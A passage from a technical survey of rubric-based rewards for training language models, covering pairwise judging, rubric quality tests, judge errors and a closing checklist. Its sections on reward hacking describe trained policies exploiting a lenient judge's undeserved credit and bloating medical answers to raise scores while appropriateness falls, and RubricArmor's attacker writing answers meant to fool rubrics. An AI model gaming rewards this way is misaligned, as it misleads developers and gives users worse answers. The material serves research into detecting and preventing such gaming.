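Three professional annotators also preferred RcRL's stories. They each compared 500 pairs and chose RcRL's story over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare RcRL with a model trained on absolute scores, so this result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that scoring answers against one another works better than absolute scoring.

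Comparing answers helped only slightly on HealthBench. RcRL, using 13 general criteria, improved the untrained model's score by 14.6%, while the same curriculum with absolute scores improved it by 13.4%. On the subset whose criteria several physicians had validated, the gains were 25.4% with comparisons and 23.9% with absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to judge in isolation than the quality of a plot. This suggests using comparisons for matters of degree and separate verdicts for facts. In the email rubric, for example, a program can check the word limit, and a grader can check each email for the right date without comparing it with another.

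### Criteria chosen for each pair

RcRL compares every pair on the same criteria. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that a rubric written in advance can't anticipate what will matter in a particular comparison. They also object that separate scores require the judge to apply the same standard across prompts, criteria and calls. Their system, OpenRS, gives the judge a meta-rubric, a guide to writing criteria and setting their weights, and leaves the criteria themselves until the judge has seen both answers:

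1. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following the meta-rubric.
3. It scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A separate calculation takes the weighted average of these scores.

In comparing email 3 with email 4, OpenRS might give email 3 a score of 2 for explaining the cause (weight 2), 1 for moving towards a remedy (weight 2) and −1 for length (weight 1). The weighted average is (4 + 2 − 1)/5 = 1. Unlike a win rate, this scale distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one.

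With Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct as the judge, OpenRS agreed with the labelled preferences more often than a version that scored each answer alone:

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese subset |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer scored alone | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Criteria written from the prompt only | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Both answers visible, no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 |

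The second row is the most useful to a developer who already has a rubric. OpenRS did no better than separate scoring when the judge wrote its criteria before seeing the answers. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from choosing criteria that fit the pair of answers, rather than from comparison alone.

During reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues pick one answer from the group at random as an anchor and compare each of the others only with it. This takes less time than comparing every pair, but it makes the scores less comparable because the criteria change with each pair. Email 1 might lose a point for its tone, for example, while none of the criteria for email 3 cover tone. If the anchor is very poor, several other answers may tie at the maximum score.

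The OpenRS reward was tested on an in-house model with 235 billion parameters. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separately scored rubrics and 71.3 with OpenRS. More than half of OpenRS's lead over separate scoring came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where it scored 54.4 against 49.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, OpenRS had the lowest score of the three (81.2, against 82.2 for the reward model).

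### Lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two ways of judging with human judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate work. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the answers with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task or compared them in pairs.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
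|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, average over tasks | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations exaggerate the difference. Each task has only three quality levels to rank, and the correlation pools about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, so a modest tendency to pick the better answer is enough to produce an almost perfect ranking. In the individual judgments, the advantage is smaller, at 13 points, although the rubric scores were still barely better than chance.

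The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Saturated and unreached criteria cause the same problem in training. When a criterion did separate two answers, it usually favoured the better one. GPT-5.4 and seven other models also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers, so the advantage isn't limited to human judges.

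The time saving depends on the number of answers. Three answers need three rubric scores or three comparisons, so comparing took about 40% as long as scoring. Eight answers would need eight scores or 28 comparisons. At the same median times, scoring would take 38 minutes and comparing would take 54 minutes.

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade legal answers, objects that the prompts varied every dimension of quality together, so an excellent answer was supposed to be deeper, more precise, more complete and clearer. In practice, one lawyer may spot an issue that another misses but argue it less well, and a rubric is designed to record such differences. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues also tried mixed quality profiles and found a similar advantage for comparison, but only with models as judges.

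Length is another possible explanation. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer intended to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues had the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one and asked lawyers to repeat 300 of the comparisons. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers favoured length for its own sake. Still, it suggests that a training reward based on comparisons can encourage longer answers.

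The study also leaves this section's main question open, because the lawyers gave one overall preference and didn't compare answers criterion by criterion. The nearest evidence in Nagl's survey is a study of 205 student scripts from four US law exams. GPT-5's grades tracked the professors' closely when it scored each script with the professor's rubric, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric did no better.

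### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. The table shows how much work it takes to judge eight answers on ten criteria, with a separate call for each criterion. The last column counts an answer every time it appears in a call.

| Method | Judge calls | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 80 | 80 |
| Every pair, in one order | 280 | 560 |
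| Every pair, in both orders | 560 | 1,120 |
| Each answer against one anchor | 70 | 140 |
| Whole group at once | 10 | 80 |

RcRL needs 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are in use, whereas judging each answer separately would take 104 judgments. Motwani and colleagues could run this many comparisons with a small judge, but they suggest tournaments for larger groups. Even with a single anchor, judging took 45% of the time for each OpenRS training step on 128 GPUs. A judge can also assess all ten criteria in one call, which requires a tenth as many calls, but its overall assessment of an answer may then influence every verdict.

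*Tournament-GRPO* has the judge apply the rubric to small sets of answers over several rounds instead of comparing every pair. With three rounds, this reduced judge calls per prompt from 28 to 21 and training time from 89 hours to 68. The trained policy scored 39.0 when answers were scored separately, 46.3 when every pair was compared and 52.3 with the tournament. Surprisingly, the tournament did better than comparing every pair, despite using fewer calls. Seeing several answers together may help the judge, but the difference could also come from variation between training runs.

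### Judging the whole group at once

Showing the judge every answer at once and asking for a ranking takes the fewest judge calls. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) has several judges rank the full group, with ties allowed. An answer with rank $r$ in a group of $K$ scores $(K-r)/(K-1)$, and tied answers share the average of their ranks. On criterion C, email 3 ranks 1, email 1 ranks 2, and emails 2 and 4 tie at 3.5. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, the same as their win rates from six separate comparisons.

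Seeing the whole group also helps the judge notice what the answers share. For example, an opening sentence that seems thoughtful in one email might seem formulaic when all four emails contain it.

A single ranking may also be more stable. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, scored eight answers to each of 500 prompts four times. The rewards varied less between repetitions when the judge ranked the answers together (mean variance 0.016) than when it scored them separately (0.026). However, a reward can also have low variance because it hardly distinguishes between answers, so a better test would compare the variation between repetitions with the differences between answers.

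Long answers may not all fit comfortably in one prompt, and a judge may lose track of details in a group of 16. For such cases, *RankBuffer* (2026) divides the answers into rough levels of quality, ranks them within smaller sets and joins these rankings into a complete one.

### Order bias and circular preferences

Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose the judge picks whichever email comes first when two are equally good. If email 2 comes before email 4, their win rates on C become 0.33 and 0 instead of 0.17 each, and training reinforces a difference that doesn't exist.

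In their benchmark tests, Jia and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, accepted a preference only if the two verdicts agreed, and otherwise counted the pair as "Same". This restores the tie between the two emails. Showing each pair once in a random order takes half as many comparisons and removes the bias on average, but the policy still trains on the noise in each group.

Preferences can also be circular, with the judge preferring P to R, R to Q and Q to P. This happens easily with overall verdicts. Suppose three emails rank as follows, and the judge prefers whichever email is better on two of the three criteria:

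| Email | Cause | Remedy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Q | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| R | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

P beats R on cause and remedy, R beats Q on cause and brevity, and Q beats P on remedy and brevity, so choosing the winner of each pair by the number of criteria won produces a circle. Comparing answers on one criterion at a time avoids this, because each criterion gives a clear order. A circle can still occur when a criterion is vague. For example, "offers a remedy" might mean the largest discount in one comparison and the quickest help in the next.

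The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single level of quality, so it treats circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as random errors. Motwani and colleagues' theory therefore can't indicate how often a real judge would produce them. When the judge compares every pair, three answers in a circle get equal win rates. With an anchor or a tournament, the result depends on which answers are compared. OpenRS may be more prone to circles than RcRL, since its criteria can change from one pair to the next.

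### Restoring an absolute standard

Each comparison awards one point in total, so the average win rate in a group is always one half. A policy averages 0.5 on criterion C whether it never offers a remedy or always offers a generous one. Motwani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the policy can't raise its average reward by exploiting a lenient judge. It can still exploit the judge's biases to win comparisons, and this wouldn't show up in the average.

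The training reward therefore can't show progress or give developers the pass rates they need to find saturated and unreached criteria. Methods that compare a user's current rewards with past ones, such as P-GRPO, would get the same average of 0.5 from every user's history. Nagl similarly argues that a student's exam grade shouldn't depend on who else took the exam.

The lack of a fixed standard also affects groups in which every answer is good. If all four emails state the new date clearly, judging each one separately on A gives equal verdicts, so A doesn't affect their relative scores. But a judge that has to pick a winner may favour the email that repeats the date or puts it in capitals, and the policy will learn to write that way.

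Several methods add an absolute check to prevent such results. *Prioritizing the Best* ranks only the answers that have passed a verifier. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* skips the policy update when every answer in a group fails a fixed requirement. OpenRS adds a bonus to an answer's reward for each checkable requirement it meets, such as a word limit, and subtracts the same amount for each one it misses.

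For the emails, a developer could keep separate verdicts on A, B and D and split C's two points. One point would be reserved for emails that offer a remedy, and the other would be multiplied by the win rate. The advantages would then be +1.28 for email 1, +0.68 for email 3 and −0.98 for the other two. Email 3 still gains from coming closest to a remedy, but its advantage no longer matches email 1's. The first email to offer a remedy would also earn the reserved point, which would raise the pass rate on C above zero.

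## Testing whether a rubric rewards real improvement

Training might raise the average reward for late-project emails from 0.6 to 0.9 because the emails improved. The reward might also rise because the judge started to credit remedies that the emails don't contain, or because the emails meet all four criteria but put the new date after five paragraphs of apology. The reward curve looks the same in each case, so a developer needs to test the rubric before training, test the judge that applies it, and check the trained policy against something other than the reward it was trained on.

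### Comparing generated rubrics with human ones

A quick first test of a rubric is whether it helps a judge pick the better of two answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,147 answer pairs for this test. The pairs come from existing preference datasets and were chosen for difficulty, such as those in which the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or has better formatting. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six criteria.

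The table shows how often four of the seven judges tested chose the better answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because these pairs were designed to be hard, and two of the judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric.

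More computation didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will come to over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The generated rubric misses this and checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%.

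Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria with the human ones. Depending on the method, the generated rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be valid, since the annotators listed only essential criteria.

A closer match didn't reliably mean better judging either. Rubrics from RocketEval, a checklist method, scored 38.3 on a measure that combines coverage and precision, while those from an OpenRubrics-style prompt scored 31.5. But with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the RocketEval rubrics led to slightly less accurate judgments (56.6% against 58.1%).

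### Looking for known faults

A developer without expert rubrics can still read the generated ones for common faults. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine, in a taxonomy called RIFT. For the late-project email, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Has a suitable tone" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Gives the correct date", when the judge doesn't know the date |
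| Several requirements in one | "Gives the new date and offers a remedy" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the new date |
| Misalignment | "Describes the history of the project" |
| Rigidity | "Offers a 10% discount", when other remedies would do |
| Redundancy | "Gives the cause" and "explains what went wrong" |
| Hackability | "Mentions a remedy", which "we can't offer a remedy" meets |
| Miscalibrated weights | The word limit counts for more than the new date |

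To check the weights, Aich and colleagues ask a panel of $N$ experts whether each criterion is essential. If $n$ of them say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio runs from −1 (nobody calls the criterion essential) to 1 (everybody does). Suppose all five experts call the new date essential, four the remedy, two the cause and one the word limit. The ratios are then 1, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.6, and their rank correlation with the email rubric's weights is 0.95. If the developer had swapped the weights of the date and the word limit, the correlation would be −0.95.

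The panel's votes also show that an answer can fail something important and keep most of its points. Most of these experts call the date and the remedy essential, but an email without a remedy can still earn 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Across 60 expert-written rubrics for office and command-line tasks, an answer in the worst case of this kind kept 95% of its score on average.

In 10 of the 48 rubrics that Aich and colleagues could rank, the weights conflicted with the votes of a panel of five personas, all played by GPT-5.5. Some of these conflicts may come from the model's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

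Aich and colleagues also tested whether such measurements can identify a fault. They damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways to make 720 faulty versions and calculated 17 measures of quality. On the 480 versions in the main test, a simple classifier named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the same 480 versions and the 60 clean rubrics, with "none" as a possible answer, and was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics, which the classifier didn't have to identify. The classifier also used the change between the clean rubric and the damaged one, while Claude was given only one version of each. A developer has no clean version for comparison, so the measures are more useful as a guide to reading a rubric than as an automatic diagnosis.

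Some measures of quality can also give flawed rubrics higher scores. Merging several criteria into one raised the average relevance score, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Selecting rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to favour merged criteria, which are hard to judge.

### Acting on the criteria

A rubric can read well and still point the policy in a useless direction. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, test this directly. A model edits an answer, changing as little as possible, until it meets every generated criterion. A judge then scores the original and edited answers with an expert's rubric. The result is

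$$Q=\frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit}-\text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria missed before}}$$

Email 4 states the new date and is under 150 words, but it gives no cause and offers no remedy. A generated rubric might ask for an apology, the cause and a phone number. The edited email contains all three but exceeds the word limit. It now gives the cause but is too long, so it still meets two of the expert's four criteria. $Q$ is therefore (2 − 2)/2 = 0, meaning that satisfying the generated rubric has not improved the email by the expert's standard.

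In the study, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited answers to 105 HealthBench prompts. Three models wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers. Editing the answers to meet every generated criterion significantly raised the expert score only when Opus-5 had written the rubric, and even then $Q$ was 11%. Editing them to fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect, as the answers then failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

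Conventional comparisons with the expert rubrics didn't reveal this difference. The generated rubrics scored moderately on similarity of wording, correlation with expert scores and ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The similarity score also depended heavily on the definition of a match, falling from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to imply the other.

Similarity can mislead because it also counts criteria that answers already meet, such as "states the new date". Training depends on whether meeting the missed criteria improves the answer, and the missed criteria were the weaker ones. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited an answer to meet one generated criterion that the answer had missed, 82% to 87% of the edits did not improve it on any expert criterion.

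The result depends on how good the answers already are. GPT-5.6-Terra is a strong model, and a weaker policy's answers may have basic omissions that any sensible rubric would catch. Gunjal and colleagues did improve Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench score with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. A developer should therefore run the test on answers from the policy about to be trained. The test's edits are also small, whereas training can change an answer's whole structure. Generated criteria that fail the test may still help keep answers from getting worse.

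### Checking the judge

Even with human rubrics, the best judge in *RubricBench* was wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge recorded that one answer didn't provide it, but still chose that answer for its better explanation. A developer can prevent this kind of trade-off by having the judge return only a verdict for each criterion and using a program to combine the verdicts.

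The judge can give these verdicts one at a time, or read the whole rubric and give them all together, which takes fewer calls but may let one verdict influence another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive language models both ways. They compared them with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read the whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted verdict, without an explanation. The test used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, all with human labels.

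In both modes, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, even though the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. Reading the whole rubric at once can therefore be good enough. But a given language model may be more accurate in one mode than the other, so a developer should compare the two modes on a sample of hand-labelled verdicts.

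With separate verdicts, the language models agreed with physicians on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated many of these errors. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

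For training, undeserved credit is the most dangerous kind of error, because the policy can learn to produce whatever earns it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Judge | Undeserved credit, medicine | Undeserved credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
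| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, and it was the training judge for the main results in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Choosing a better judge seems to help more than asking the same one several times. In a test of chatbot answers with synthetic labels, *Autorubric* found exact agreement of 60.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, 51.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Combining three or five verdicts from Gemini added at most 1.1 points. Each configuration ran only once.

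### When the judge gives undeserved credit

The reward hacking study then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The panel of three stronger models graded the model's answers to held-out prompts with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from the verdicts, not the criteria.

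Every 25 steps, the study looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits an email for giving the cause (weight 2) and offering a remedy (weight 2), but none of the three panel members finds a remedy. The rate is 2/4, or 50%.

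With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini in medicine.

Part of the increase could be less worrying, because as genuine gains run out, chance errors make up more of the new credits even if they are no more common than before. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was benefiting from the judge's errors. That policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Each configuration was trained only once.

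GPT-5.4 sorted all 53,447 undeserved credits into three types:

| Type | Share | How it might look in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as all of it | 36.0% | The email gives the new date but not the old one, and the criterion requires both |
| The judge supplies what the answer doesn't say | 34.6% | "We value your business" counts as a remedy |
| Something related counts as a match | 29.4% | "There were some issues" counts as the cause |

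GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same, so clearer criteria could help with either judge. For the first type, a developer can split the criterion, as long as each part is useful to the reader on its own.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Better verdicts don't help if the rubric omits what matters. To test for this, the study had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained policy's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts when they judged without it.

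On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, answers met more of the criteria for containing something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of those for being correct or avoiding a fault (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). The study didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so this explanation is untested.

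A held-out benchmark can have the same weakness. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but 76.1% of the rubric weight also goes to content. The policy's HealthBench score rose throughout this run, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates two kinds of criteria in HealthBench. Some are specific to each conversation, while others were agreed on by several physicians and test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. After training on a weighted sum, Qwen3-4B rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physician-agreed ones, with the same judge scoring both. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

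The study found a sign of the problem before any training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

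Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one more item and score higher. A developer can test any rubric with similar edits in an afternoon. For the email, they could remove the new date, add a vague sentence about compensation and check whether the reward rises or falls.

### Grouping small criteria into broader ones

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to stop rewarding each small criterion separately. The method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five broader groups, such as ruling out an emergency, ordering tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

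$$R=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{k\in g}q_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$. The value $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, or avoids the fault the criterion describes, and 0 otherwise.

In the email rubric, the date and the cause could form one group, worth 5 points, and the remedy and the word limit another, worth 3. Without the groups, a short email that gives the cause and the remedy but no date scores 0.625, the same as email 3, which gives the date and the cause but runs too long. With the groups, email 3 keeps its 0.625 and the email without a date falls to 0.375. But email 2, which gives the date and stays short, completes neither group and falls from 0.5 to 0, so a poor choice of groups can create new mistakes.

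ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. If the clause applies, the answer gets no points for that group, whatever else it contains. The first group's clause might apply if the client has to read past three paragraphs to find the date. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the judge then gives one verdict per group.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, averaged over three runs. Appropriateness is the score on the criteria that several physicians agreed on, and coverage is the score on the conversation-specific criteria.

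| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness and improved coverage, but it still scored well below the untrained policy. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the gain seems to come from judging related criteria together. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while keeping the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

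Length alone doesn't explain the drop. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained policy's. The policy can still gain points by adding material, because points from different groups add up.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Methods that rewrite a rubric during training can respond to a weakness once the policy has started to exploit it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the weakness first. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

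1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion.
2. The judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and another model confirms that its flaw is serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the change addresses the flaw and keeps the other valid criteria.

For the email, the attacker might write "The new date is 17 March, unless it changes again." This sentence meets criterion A because it states the new date, but the client can't plan around it. The repaired criterion could require a firm commitment to the date. This process revises the rubric for each prompt without training any model.

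With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judging, RubricArmor picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets. The best competing method scored 74.0%, and rubrics written directly from the prompt scored 70.1%. In ablations, RubricArmor scored 72.8% when its sample answers were not written to exploit the rubric, and 71.7% when it looked for weaknesses without writing answers. Writing answers that try to exploit the rubric therefore seems to improve accuracy.

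Yang and colleagues also report the best results after reinforcement learning in 13 of 15 settings across three policies. This is more relevant than accuracy on answer pairs, but it doesn't show how often the trained policies still exploited their rubrics.

The method can't anticipate every attack. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The repair adds a check for that error, but a policy could then make a different false claim. A general criterion against false statements would cover more cases, but the judge would need the relevant facts to apply it.

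### Deciding when to stop

The reward hacking study also tested a signal that needs no judge during training. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The method then compares the probability of those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\bigl[\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\bigr]$$

Each $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The study subtracts the value with the rubric from the value without it and calls the difference, $\Delta$, the self-internalisation gap. If $\ell$ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

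In the four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both peaked partway through training, although the training reward continued to rise. A developer could have used the peak in $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel.

This signal can't detect what the rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained policy. The damage can also come early in training. In a retrained version of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so waiting for the reward to level off would mean acting far too late.

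### A small training run

*Autorubric* includes a training run small enough for most developers to repeat. The run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AdvancedIF, a set of detailed instructions with expert-written rubrics. It used 402 prompts, about four-fifths for training and 81 for validation. Gemini-3-Flash judged the answers, and 50 training steps cost about $12 in judge calls.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The study scored the policy on the validation prompts every five steps and picked step 25, which had the highest score of the ten checkpoints. By then, the validation score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30. Average answer length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so longer answers don't explain the higher score.

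The same 81 prompts were used to choose the checkpoint and to measure its gain, which makes the gain look larger than it is. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference between two average scores. If training had changed nothing and the ten scores varied independently, the best of them would still beat the starting score by about 0.018 on average. Choosing the highest score could therefore account for a good part of the 0.039 gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 does not correct for this selection.

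The study then had the untrained policy and the step-25 policy write new answers, and used GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge to grade them. The improvement was smaller, at 0.023, with a p-value of 0.243. The trained policy may be slightly better, but the result is also compatible with no improvement. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, this result can't show whether the first gain was specific to Gemini.

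On IFEval, performance stayed level or improved on eight of nine types of instruction, but this change wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.28). The run shows that rubric training works technically at low cost and that the score can rise without longer answers. It doesn't establish that the policy follows instructions better. A developer would need about 460 test prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one found with the second judge. They would also need to repeat the training, since all these figures come from one run.

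### A checklist

1. Set aside criteria that training never uses. They should cover accuracy, relevance and what an answer should avoid, and ask whether it gets the main decision right.
2. Have a second judge from another model family grade the same answers as the first. Track how often only the training judge gives credit, and read some of those answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that share of the physician criteria rose from about a quarter to nearly half.
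3. Ask people to compare answers from before and after training, without telling them which is which or showing them the rubric. Model judges can't replace this step. On science prompts in the same study, one judge preferred the untrained policy 1.2% of the time and another 90.3%.
4. Record answer length at every checkpoint, and include some pairs of similar length in the human comparison, because length can sway people too, as it may have done in *JUDGMENTBENCH*.
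5. Write down a stopping rule before training. For example, check every 25 steps and stop when the held-out score has fallen twice in a row, even if the reward is still rising. Then measure the chosen checkpoint on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
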